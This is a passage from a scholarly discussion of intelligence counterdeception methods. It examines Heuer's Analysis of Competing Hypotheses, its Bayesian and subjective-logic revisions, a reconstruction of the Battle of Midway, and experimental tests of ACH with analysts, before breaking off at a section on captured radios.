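An analyst who counts one network as five sources stays confident in the lie even after three true sightings against it. Heuer's matrix makes this mistake easy because it gives each report its own row and doesn't show when several rows share a source. Sightings need the same care, since three lookouts who saw the same column of trucks have supplied only one sighting.

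### Stech and Elsässer's revision

Stech and Elsässer feared that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive, because it does not guard against the mistake in the krypton example, where nobody asked how likely the gas was without enrichment. In their revised version, ACH-CD (for "counter-deception"), analysts estimate the probability of each item of evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(E | H), and if it is false, P(E | not H). They must also include suitable forms of deception in the list of hypotheses.

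In an invented example, analysts put the odds of a uranium enrichment programme at 1 to 9, and would detect krypton in 90% of countries that have one. If they assume that they would detect it in only 5% of other countries, L is 18 and the odds rise to 2 to 1. If pipeline tests and bluffs make the true figure 60%, L is 1.5 and the odds should rise only to 1 to 6.

The criticism is a little unfair to Heuer. His chapter suggests an optional numerical version, in which analysts estimate for each cell how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. If the list of hypotheses is complete, they can also calculate P(E | not H) by averaging the estimates for the other hypotheses in the row, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Stech and Elsässer worked from a simplified outline of the steps. Still, Pope and colleagues give a reason why analysts might go wrong even with the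 right instructions. When evidence looks like a cause of the event, as an enemy leader's hostility looks like a cause of war, people tend to reason forwards from the evidence to the hypothesis. They enter the probability of war given the hostility where they should enter the probability of the hostility given war.

Asking about "not H" may also help analysts notice hypotheses they have missed. If five reports point to an attack at A, the analyst has to estimate how likely those reports would be if no attack were coming there. That requires imagining how else the reports could have arisen, and one obvious answer is a feint.

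Stech and Elsässer wrote software to find the evidence most worth looking for. The version for battlefield problems generates plans the enemy could use to reach his goals and turns them into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects with probabilities. It then calculates P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H) for each observable event. The results show which events the enemy must hide, which he might fake, and which don't help determine whether H is true. They often include events whose absence would be informative.

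In the example of A and B, an army that means to attack at B must move fuel, bridging equipment and field hospitals towards B, however many reports it plants about A. An aircraft sent to look for fuel dumps near B is therefore more useful than a sixth agent near A. The flight can also produce evidence against H2, which no number of further reports about A could do. If the aircraft finds no dumps, and would almost certainly have seen them had they been there, H2 becomes less likely.

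The revision also separates local deception, which affects a single observation, from global deception, which is the enemy's coordinated plan. Local deception includes an agent inventing a story to get more money, and Stech and Elsässer also apply the term to accidents such as a broken sensor. One photograph can't show whether fog or a deliberate smokescreen has hidden a ship. Over many observations, Stech and Elsässer expect coordinated lies to agree across different times and sources, while accidents and greedy agents produce no consistent pattern. That would help to distinguish a plan from a run of bad luck, but honest reports also agree, as when five agents all point to A before a real attack there.

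### Midway from the Japanese side

Stech and Elsässer tried their method on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to invade Midway and destroy the American fleet when it came to defend the island. The Americans had reconstructed more than 90% of the plan, largely by breaking Japanese codes. Their carriers waited near the island while false radio traffic made them appear to be in the South Pacific. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

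The reconstruction aims to establish what Japanese planners could have concluded from their own information. H1, the hypothesis they preferred, was that the Americans would be surprised and would send their carriers only after the invasion. H2 was that the Americans would be surprised and would not respond. H3, which was true, was that the carriers would be waiting. Japanese officers had raised these possibilities separately in planning sessions and war games, but they never weighed all the evidence against all three. In a war game in May, someone proposed that American carriers might appear on the fleet's flank during the attack on Midway, and the umpire prevented any effective planning for it.

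Stech and Elsässer scored 18 items against the three hypotheses, first with plain ACH and then with their revision. The last item is a scout plane's report that American carriers were within 150 miles, which arrived at 8.20 on the morning of the battle, about two hours before American dive bombers struck. Nobody could have used it to plan the operation. The table gives the number of items against each hypothesis with and without it:

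| | H1: surprised, will respond | H2: surprised, will not respond | H3: waiting in ambush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ACH, 18 items | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Plain ACH, without the last report | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| ACH-CD, 18 items | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| ACH-CD, without the last report | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Heuer's rule is to choose the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. Under that rule, plain ACH selects H2, which was false. The revised version selects H3 by a single item, and H3 ties with H2 if the scout plane's report is left out. Stech and Elsässer conclude only that H1 was no better supported than its rivals. That would have been worth knowing, because the whole operation depended on H1.

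The matrix also includes evidence that the Americans planted. In both versions, the false radio traffic counts for H1 and against H3, and an intercepted message that Midway was short of water counts for H1. The Americans had sent that message unencoded as bait, to confirm that the target the Japanese called "AF" was Midway. Another item, a Japanese staff estimate of 2 June that the Americans might be preparing an ambush, never reached the carriers. It is listed as evidence for H3, although it was already a conclusion about H3.

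A Bayesian network gave a far more decisive answer. Stech and Elsässer set the starting probabilities at 70% for H1, 20% for H2, 9% for H3 and 1% for anything else. With the evidence up to the end of May, H3 rose to 70%, and by 3 June it stood at 98%, with H1 below 2%. A shift that large requires the evidence as a whole to be at least 380 times as likely under H3 as under H1. Much the same evidence had produced nearly even scores in the tables, so the network's confidence comes from how strongly Stech and Elsässer weighted particular items. They call the starting probabilities "notional", and they also chose the likelihoods, 62 years after the battle, when knowing where the carriers had been made it easy to recognise the revealing items.

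A stronger test would give the evidence to people who did not know the outcome, and would include operations where no ambush was waiting. If the method predicted ambushes in those cases too, its success at Midway would mean little. The reconstruction also assumes that Japanese commanders would have acted on a matrix. They had identified several of the problems that led to their defeat, but either dismissed these problems or adopted half-measures.

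### Recording uncertainty

Pope and colleagues proposed a different repair, ACH-SL. It uses subjective logic, a calculus that records how much an analyst does not know. An opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate. An analyst who knows nothing has an uncertainty of 1. An analyst with strong but evenly balanced evidence has a belief and a disbelief of 0.5 each and no uncertainty. With a base rate of one half, both would give a probability of 50%, but the first should revise that estimate much more readily when a new report arrives.

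The calculus gives less weight to information from unreliable sources. In one example, a source with a reliability of 0.6 reports something that would justify a belief of 0.95 if the source were fully reliable. The analyst ends up with a belief of 0.57, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.40. If five such sources agree and the analyst combines them as independent, belief rises to 0.84 and uncertainty falls to 0.12. But if one enemy officer wrote all five reports, the single-source figures are the correct ones. Pope and colleagues recognise the danger of a hidden common source, but their formula for combining opinions cannot detect one, so the analyst still has to find out who wrote the reports.

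ACH-SL also reduces the certainty of beliefs as they age, which would have been useful at Midway. Japanese aircraft correctly identified two American carriers near the Solomon Islands on 15 and 16 May, and Stech and Elsässer count the sighting in their tables as evidence against an ambush nearly three weeks later. If certainty about a ship's position halved every week, about 15% of it would have remained on the day of the battle.

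Pope and colleagues also object to Heuer's fourth step, in which analysts set aside evidence that does not discriminate between the hypotheses. An enemy may fake a few strong indicators and neglect many weak ones. Ten independent details, each only 1.25 times more likely under H2 than under H1, multiply the odds in favor of H2 by about nine. If the odds were 7 to 1 in favor of H1, these details would make H2 slightly more probable. Heuer told analysts to remove only items without diagnostic value and to keep a list of them, but an analyst who marks cells with pluses and minuses would probably record each of these details as consistent with both hypotheses.

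Other parts of ACH-SL are meant to signal deception. One measure shows whether the evidence all points the same way on a hypothesis, and another shows how closely the beliefs drawn from different items agree. When the evidence conflicts and a few items disagree sharply with the rest, Pope and colleagues advise the analyst to check whether those items are reliable. This advice could backfire against a deception that confirms what the analyst already expects. The five planted reports agree with one another, and the true sighting near B disagrees with them. An analyst who therefore judged the sighting unreliable would dismiss the wrong evidence, as Heuer feared alert analysts would. If the enemy had hidden his troops completely, all the evidence would agree and there would be no signal. Pope and colleagues say that their measures detect anomalies that may indicate deception, and that further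 work is needed to judge how likely deception is.

### An enemy who knows the method

The CIA put Heuer's book on its public website, so an enemy can learn that analysts trained in ACH look for diagnostic evidence, and can try to supply some. Stech and Elsässer say a deception planner could use the list their software produces to decide what to hide and what to simulate. They also describe the "double play", in which the deceiver lets the truth appear in a weak and suspicious form so that the target rejects it.

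An enemy can also exploit the fear of deception. Suppose he intends to attack at A and plants a sighting near B. An analyst who counts inconsistencies concludes that A is a feint, and the defenders move their troops to the wrong place. The calculation with probabilities is vulnerable too. The sighting had an L of 3 in favour of H2 because it was, say, 30% likely under H2 and 10% likely under H1. If there is a one in four chance that an enemy attacking at A would plant such a sighting, its probability under H1 rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 32.5%, and it no longer favours H2. An enemy known to plant such clues can therefore make genuine sightings worthless too.

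Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, describes similar tactics against analysts who investigate computer attacks. An attacker can imitate another group, arrange the evidence so that no explanation fits well and the analyst never reaches a conclusion, or strengthen a plausible but false explanation until the analyst acts on it. Pareschi concedes that no method can fully neutralise an adversary who models the method. His defence is to withhold judgment unless the leading explanation passes a set score and beats its incompatible rivals by a set margin. In an invented case, sophisticated criminals score 0.832, a patient state intelligence service 0.812, and a state imitating criminals 0.799. All three pass the threshold of 0.75, but the leader is only 0.02 ahead, and the required margin is 0.10. The analyst therefore names no culprit and reports what evidence would decide between them, such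 as whether the intruders try to make money from their access.

Meanwhile, the defender can take measures that suit every remaining explanation. A general facing the 7 to 3 odds on A and B could keep a reserve that can reach either place. The rule does not stop an attacker who wants the analyst to remain undecided, or one who makes the false explanation convincing enough to pass both tests. As Pareschi acknowledges, it also cannot score an explanation that nobody has proposed, so like ACH it depends on the list of explanations.

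Analysts can also rely on evidence that is hard to fake. Porter (2016), in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, warns that hackers now plant technical traces that point to someone else, and that the analysts with the most training in detecting deception may be the least suited to detecting this kind. These traces take little more than typing to create. Porter recommends adding questions about organisation to an ACH exercise, such as how many people the operation would need, who could pay them, and how they could keep it secret. The Russian-backed group APT29 used emails that resembled ordinary spam and techniques available to individual hackers, but it worked and recovered from its victims' countermeasures faster than any loose collection of activists could have. Such evidence can distinguish a government from a small group of amateurs, but it is less useful for showing which government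 is responsible.

Heuer wrote that neither ACH nor any other procedure guarantees a correct answer, because the result still depends on fallible judgments about incomplete information. He claimed only that ACH improves the odds and leaves a record that other people can check. If colleagues can see that a conclusion depends on five reports, they can ask who sent them. An enemy who knows this has to corrupt the specific evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses and hide its common origin, which is harder than producing many reports that agree with what the analyst already thinks.

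The defender can also create evidence that the enemy has not prepared for. The American message about Midway's water supply worked because the Japanese did not recognise it as a test. They reported that "AF" was short of water, which was very likely if AF was Midway and very unlikely otherwise. Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have tested its own beliefs in late May with a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia. If no American carriers had responded, Japanese officers would have had reason to doubt the radio traffic that placed the carriers in that area.

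## Controlled tests of analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer claimed that ACH improves an analyst's odds of being right. To test this, researchers give the same problem to two similar groups, only one of which uses the method. The main evidence comes from six experiments, reported in seven articles. None was designed to test ACH against a deceiver, but they tested skills needed for counterdeception, such as weighing unwelcome evidence and noticing when two reports are really one.

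### A long case file

A 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner shows the problem that ACH is meant to solve, although it did not involve ACH. US Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs on a battlefield scenario and judged which of three routes the enemy would take. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported each of the two likeliest routes, and nine were neutral. This balanced evidence gave them no reason to become more confident, but their confidence tended to rise, whichever route they had first chosen. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their view, but they gave such reports less weight, often called them neutral, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception, an error that Heuer had predicted.

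*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown, Lehner and colleagues, 2004), a report from the American research corporation MITRE, describes an experiment on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. The team recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Half the participants, chosen at random, took an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read the evidence. The others only read the evidence.

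The case was the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, the cause of which nobody has conclusively established. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and sabotage explanations, and the last two weakened both. By the end, the researchers considered friction the best-supported explanation, with two items against it, compared with four against ramming and five against sabotage.

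After each round, participants divided 100 points among the explanations. Between the first round and the last, the friction explanation rose from 23 points to 32 in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group. But ramming was still the favourite in both groups, and individual answers varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference.

Cheikes and colleagues also measured whether people who were more confident in an explanation rated the next round of evidence as more favourable to it. The correlation was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse. The bias came from giving more weight to evidence that supported the explanation they preferred.

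ACH appeared to help only the participants who had never worked as analysts. Among them, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among those with experience, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that was not significant. But the 0.77 comes from only five people. The ACH group also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, when they had a final opinion to defend. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that this delay mattered among experienced participants, but the same check was inconclusive for the inexperienced ones, the only group ACH appeared to help.

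### Fifty British analysts

The most informative trial gave 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation a problem with a calculable answer. They had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to take half a day of ACH training and then use the method. The other 25 worked however they liked and had the training afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyses the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines their written working.

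The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. The captive, for example, was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and 10% of the Acanda. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, an analyst can find the answer by multiplying each tribe's population share by the probability of each item of evidence in that tribe. This extends Zlotnick's rule to four hypotheses. The captive was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46%.

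The published figures also show what Heuer's scoring rule could have achieved. Suppose an item counts as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half the tribe's members match the captive on it:

| Tribe | Share of population | Inconsistent items | Probability if all tribes were the same size | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
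| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

The count produces a three-way tie and puts the second most likely tribe last. Giving double weight to characteristics that only 10% of a tribe share does not break the tie. The fourth column shows that the evidence alone slightly favours the Acanda, who are the least likely answer because there are so few of them. An analyst who handled the 12 items perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose the wrong tribe. ACH has no step for using these base rates. Three of the 25 analysts in the ACH group used them, compared with 13 of 25 in the control group.

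Neither group did well. Nine of 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Analysts' probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, while random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that ACH made analysts less accurate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11 points worse with ACH to 2 points better, so any benefit on this problem was probably small.

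The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. When the same analysts judged only whether the captive came from a hostile or a friendly tribe, their two answers added up to nearly 100%. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give more total probability to a set of possibilities when someone lists them separately. It could matter for deception because an analyst who adds a feint to the list may give it some probability without taking any away from the explanation he already favours.

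ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence. Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's ratings of the 12 items with a measure of how much each item improved the chance of choosing correctly. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. In the control group, analysts who rated the items better also gave more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group they were not noticeably more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows of a matrix makes people attend to each item, but that the crude scoring rule then loses the information they gain. Recognising the decisive items would still help against a deceiver, because an analyst could then check who controlled them.

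### What the analysts did with the method

The analysts' written work shows that most did not follow their training. Only five of the 25 in the ACH group ranked the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as Heuer's fifth step requires. Nineteen combined the evidence for and against each tribe, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it uses all the information. All but one of the analysts used the evidence-rating scale inconsistently, and nine reached final conclusions that did not match their matrices.

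Some steps of ACH did change how analysts worked. Fifteen analysts using ACH checked whether their conclusions would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with one control analyst. In the ACH group, 23 analysts considered all 12 items of evidence, compared with 17 in the control group. However, 14 control analysts drew a matrix like Heuer's without being told to, so the two groups' methods overlapped.

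The trial therefore measured the effect of telling an analyst to use ACH after a short course, which is what intelligence organisations do. It is weaker evidence of what the method would achieve if analysts followed it exactly. Even official manuals sometimes describe a different method from Heuer's. Dhami and colleagues point out that a British Ministry of Defence handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

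### Doubtful sources and repeated reports

The captive in the British trial had taken a fictional truth serum, so analysts could trust every answer he gave. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less reliable evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case contained a background check and claims from two informants, with the ratings that NATO intelligence uses for each informant's reliability and information. An informant might be rated "completely reliable", or as someone whose reliability could not be judged.

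Before seeing any cases, participants stated how likely a claim with each rating was to be true. Karvetski and Mandel used these estimates to calculate what each person should have concluded, and compared that with their actual conclusion. They could not measure accuracy, because the cases had no true answer.

ACH did not improve participants' answers on any measure. In both groups, answers favoured the hypothesis implied by participants' own estimates only 65% of the time. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way. Answers to the two halves of a pair differed by 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, and the gap between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups also stayed much closer to 50% than their own estimates implied. Karvetski and Mandel treat this caution as an error, which it was in this test because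 the instructions said that the sources were independent. It would be more defensible in real intelligence work, where an enemy may control both informants.

Participants also gave weight to claims from sources they had said were no better than a coin toss. Such claims should have counted equally for both hypotheses. In the ACH matrices, they still favoured the hypothesis they named, with about a third of the weight of claims from a perfectly reliable source. An enemy could exploit this error by sending many reports from sources that nobody trusts.

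*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. The most important finding for counterdeception, as Karvetski and Mandel summarise the results, is that participants using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. This tendency was stronger when it was more obvious that one item repeated the other. The analyst in the earlier example made the same mistake when he counted one enemy network as five separate agents. Participants' probabilities were also less consistent after they used ACH than before, although their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's.

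### Order, guilt and layout

Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, which tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Participants in the ACH group learned the version the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence, and worked on a scenario adapted from American intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. ACH had no significant effect on either bias. But the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it is weak evidence that ACH has no benefit.

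The possibility that a source was lying influenced the credibility judgments of Whitesmith's participants more than any other factor. Their concern about deception may have come from the scenario or from their own experience, and the finding does not show whether they suspected the right sources.

Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH on 191 law students, who read about a criminal suspect and then chose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH, and the other learned about cognitive biases. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect over ones that might incriminate him, and their ratings of his guilt did not differ. The students may have had little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

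The layout of the matrix may itself cause difficulty. In another experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university judged cases with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Some participants saw Heuer's layout, which puts the hypotheses across the top. Others saw the hypotheses down the side, and others read ordinary text. Those who saw the hypotheses down the side were the least likely to choose the answer they would get by counting only supporting evidence. This may be because that layout puts all the evidence on a hypothesis in a single row. The layout made no difference to how well participants accounted for the sources' credibility.

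Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems using Heuer's layout, but without instructions to follow his rules. About two thirds balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contradicting evidence. When the sources' credibility changed, nearly all of those who balanced the evidence changed their answer, but only a third of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence did. These results cast doubt on the assumption that untrained analysts usually look only for confirmation. However, the problems gave the Dutch participants no favoured hypothesis to defend, whereas the army analysts in 1989 had committed themselves to a route before the new reports arrived.

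### Correcting and pooling judgments

Mandel and colleagues greatly improved the British analysts' probabilities by correcting them afterwards. They first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This step reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. It helped the ACH group more, because their totals had been further above 100%, and left almost no difference in accuracy between the groups.

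Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Small groups achieved most of this gain, and adding a fourth analyst to a group of three did not significantly reduce the error further. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more consistent did not help.

The 61% reduction in error is weak evidence for pooling analysts' judgments, because averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. Extreme guesses cancel out, which moves the average towards 25% for each tribe. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have been wrong by 13 points on average, and one who copied the population shares from the question would have been wrong by about 10. The combined judgment of 50 analysts was barely better than copying the population shares. The better evidence for pooling is that larger groups of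 analysts came closer to ranking the tribes correctly, while larger sets of random numbers did not. This shows that the analysts knew something about the relative probabilities, and averaging made that knowledge easier to see.

Pooling works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person. If every analyst has received the same lie, they share an error that averaging cannot cancel. Suppose each analyst's estimate contains a shared error *b* and an independent personal error of typical size *s*. The typical error of an average of *n* estimates is then

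√(b² + s²/n)

If analysts share no error and each has a typical personal error of 20 points, averaging 25 estimates reduces the typical error to 4 points. If a lie has also shifted every estimate by 60 points in the same direction, averaging reduces the typical error only from 63 points to 60. The averages of different groups will agree closely, which may make the false conclusion look more reliable.

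Another common correction could make this worse. Mandel and colleagues note that intelligence forecasts tend to be too cautious, and that earlier research improved them by moving the probabilities away from 50%. One way is to square the odds. If a lie has led analysts to give a false conclusion an average probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, squaring the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%.

Pooling judgments helps more when some analysts have an independent source of information. Suppose 20 analysts rely on planted reports and put the probability of an attack at A at 80%, while five others have seen aerial photographs and put it at 20%. If no attack is coming there, the average of 68% is closer to the truth than 80%, but still on the wrong side of 50%. The disagreement between the two groups is more useful than the average because it shows which reports to check. An organisation that pools judgments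 should therefore record what each analyst saw.

Another alternative is to train people to structure the numbers. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to draw trees that divide an imagined population into counts, much like the earlier table of a thousand cases. Karvetski and Mandel report that the proportion who, in all eight problems, chose the hypothesis they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Practice may account for some of the gain, since the study compared the same analysts' answers before and after the instruction. An analyst can use the trees to work out how much a report should count if, say, 30% of such reports are plants, but has to estimate that percentage some other way.

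### Whether the tests are fair

Defenders of ACH can object that the British problem was unlike real intelligence work, where analysts rarely receive a complete list of hypotheses or exact probabilities and often spend weeks on a question. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason to expect a method that fails on an easy problem to succeed on a harder one.

Their reply is only partly convincing. A written matrix is supposed to help people who cannot keep all the evidence in mind, and 12 items on a single page are easy to remember. The American government's manual claims that ACH is highly effective with large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that it cites no evidence. The Iowa experiment, with 60 items, comes closer to those conditions and found no benefit for people with experience, but it was much too small to settle the question.

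The meta-analysis *Predicting Serial Position Effects* found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias and order effects work differently in intelligence problems than in other problems, which makes laboratory tests more relevant. It also concluded that order effects probably depend on how much information there is, how far people rely on memory, and whether they must account for their answers. Short exercises differ from intelligence work in all three respects, so their results may not carry over to it.

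The British trial may also have been poorly suited to detecting any benefit. An experiment with 25 people in each group will detect a medium-sized improvement only about 40% of the time. Both groups' relative probabilities were close to chance, which Mandel and colleagues acknowledge made differences between the groups harder to detect. Most analysts did not follow the method after half a day of training, so better training might have produced a larger effect. But if few analysts follow a method after ordinary training, that is a practical fault of the method as well as of the trial.

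Heuer also recommended ACH for groups, whose members can use the matrix to see exactly where they disagree. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Convertino and others, in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias remained in every group and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Since no group worked without ACH, the experiment cannot show whether the method helped. It suggests that colleagues who all believe the same lie will correct one another less than colleagues who disagree.

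The best argument for ACH may be that it leaves a record of the analyst's reasoning. In the British trial, all 25 analysts who used ACH left enough working for the researchers to check whether their conclusions followed from it, compared with 16 of the 25 control analysts. Nine of the ACH analysts reached conclusions that their matrices did not support, while all 16 control analysts who could be checked were consistent. A supervisor with the matrices could have asked those nine to explain the mismatch, but no experiment has tested whether reviewers who receive such matrices find the errors.

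Reviewers of this research have reached opposite conclusions. According to Mandel and colleagues, a 2017 article by Stephen Coulthart judged ACH effective and its evidence "highly credible". They consider this unwarranted because the earlier experiments were small and inconclusive. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, also reject the common view that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing, since analysts without one do not necessarily reason badly. Mandel co-wrote many of the critical papers, but Whitesmith and Maegherman's team also found no benefit in separate experiments. The present evidence does not justify making ACH compulsory. The evidence that it does harm is weaker, because the losses in accuracy were not significant and the clearest damage was to the consistency of people's answers.

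### The missing deceiver

None of these experiments used planted evidence to confirm a belief that participants already held. The British trial ruled out lying altogether. Karvetski and Mandel's informants might be wrong, but nobody had chosen their claims to fit what participants believed. The organisers of the Iowa experiment arranged the evidence so that early impressions would mislead, which resembles the first stage of a deception, but they then openly supplied contrary evidence, which a deceiver would not do. Whitesmith's scenario came from a real case involving fabricated intelligence, but her analysis assumed that participants started at even odds, with no false belief for a lie to strengthen.

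The experiments therefore cannot show whether ACH protects analysts against such lies. They also did not test the most important step, listing deception among the hypotheses. The main experiments supplied the hypotheses, so they could not show whether ACH makes people more likely to think of deception.

Ignoring base rates, one of the faults found in these tests, might help against a deceiver. It led analysts astray in the British trial because the population shares were accurate. But if the starting odds came from a false belief that an enemy was exploiting, an analyst who ignored them would find it easier to abandon that belief. That analyst would also raise more false alarms whenever the prevailing view was right.

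A proper test would first give participants good reasons to expect an attack at A. Half would then receive honest reports, and the other half would receive reports chosen by a deceiver who knew their expectations and wanted to hide an attack at B. Some participants in each half would use ACH, and the researchers would not mention deception to anyone in advance. They could then count misses and false alarms. If ACH raised the share of people who detected the deception from 20% to 40%, the experiment would need about 80 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of showing the difference. A harder version would let the deceiver read Heuer's instructions before choosing the reports.

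## Searching for incongruities: casework and experiments

In a search for incongruities, the analyst compares a report with genuine reports of the same kind, whereas in ACH he compares it with several explanations of what the enemy is doing. When a radio message arrives from an agent, for example, he asks whether it looks like the messages that free agents send. He can answer without first deciding whether its contents are plausible. This makes the method a promising defence against lies that confirm what he already believes, because such a lie may still be a poor copy of a real message.

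### How an imitation gives itself away

The method assumes that an imitation must differ from the real thing somewhere. A detail may be wrong or missing, or the whole may be more regular than real life. R. V. Jones, the British wartime physicist, saw a link with practical jokes, whose object he described as "the creation of an incongruity". *Cyber Counterdeception* (2014), a chapter on detecting deception by hackers, takes the phrase from his memoirs. Unlike a joker, who wants his victim to discover the incongruity eventually, a deceiver hopes that nobody will.

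Jones and Whaley both thought this gave analysts an advantage, because a deceiver has to get every visible detail right while an analyst needs to find only one mistake. *Cyber Counterdeception* contrasts their view with those of Michael Handel, who wrote that deception is persistently difficult to expose, and Scot Macdonald, who thought new technologies and channels generally favour the deceiver. Jones and Whaley are probably right that most deceptions contain a mistake, but an analyst who has the mistake in his files still has to recognise it among the oddities that honest sources produce.

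Jones's procedure for unmasking a "spoof", as Stech and Elsässer summarise it, begins by comparing different channels, such as radio intercepts, photographs and published material. A deceiver who controls one channel may not control another. Before Midway, false radio traffic placed the American carriers in the South Pacific, but the Japanese sighted none there after 17 May. Neither the traffic nor the lack of sightings proved much on its own, but two weeks of transmissions from ships that nobody saw warranted a closer look.

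The analyst then examines the oddity at finer and coarser resolution, because a deceiver usually builds an imitation to be seen from one distance. A dummy tank may look right from the air, but a closer photograph may show that it has left no tracks, and a wider one may show that fuel trucks never visit its regiment.

The third step is to check how much the observations vary, as well as their average. Suppose a real airfield launches 4, 31, 12, 38 and 15 flights on five successive days, depending on weather and repairs. An enemy simulating an airfield by radio fakes 19, 21, 20, 20 and 20. Both average 20 flights a day, but the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the real figures is about 13, while that of the false figures is less than 1. Jones also wanted analysts to check skewness, which measures whether the extreme values lie mainly on one side. Trains sometimes arrive an hour late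 but almost never an hour early. A forger who scatters invented arrival times evenly around the right average will get the skewness wrong, even if he gets the spread right.

Finally, the analyst provokes the enemy into supplying new evidence, using the operational "experiments" that Jones recommended. The American message about Midway's water supply worked in this way. Because the analyst chooses what to test, a deceiver who has prepared a convincing story may have no response ready.

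Whaley returned to the subject in 2002 with a co-author, Busby. Stech and Elsässer place Whaley and Busby's "congruity theory" and "ombudsman method" before Jones's steps in the process. Whaley and Busby look for ways of collecting information that are likely to reveal anomalies. Jones's steps then help the analyst decide whether an anomaly comes from deception, a gap in collection or a clerical error.

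Stech and Elsässer also list what different kinds of deception tend to get wrong, with examples that the Japanese could have noticed before Midway:

| What the enemy does | What may look wrong | Possible sign before Midway |
|---|---|---|
| Hides something | An important part is missing where it should be | The Japanese lost all their scouting aircraft near Midway |
| Imitates something familiar | Numbers or patterns do not match the real thing | Heavy carrier radio traffic in the South Pacific, but no sightings |
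| Invents something new | It has too little history or is too consistent | The report that Midway was short of water |
| Displays something to arouse suspicion | Some expected parts are conspicuous and others are missing | Submarines and scout planes from Midway operated beyond their normal limits |

The categories are loose enough to fit almost anything. Stech and Elsässer list the lack of carrier sightings near Midway as a sign of hiding, of decoying and of conspicuous display. But the Japanese would also have seen no carriers near Midway if the carriers really had been in the South Pacific, so on its own the lack of sightings slightly supports the cover story. It becomes suspicious only when combined with the lack of sightings in the South Pacific.

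A collection of such signs can be very persuasive. When Stech and Elsässer gave their Bayesian network only the evidence that suggested deception, the probability of an American ambush rose from 9% to over 85%. They point out that this shows the effect of isolating that evidence, and that a full assessment must also weigh the rest. An analyst who searches for incongruities and reports nothing else will tend to produce the same one-sided result.

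### The captured radios in the Netherlands

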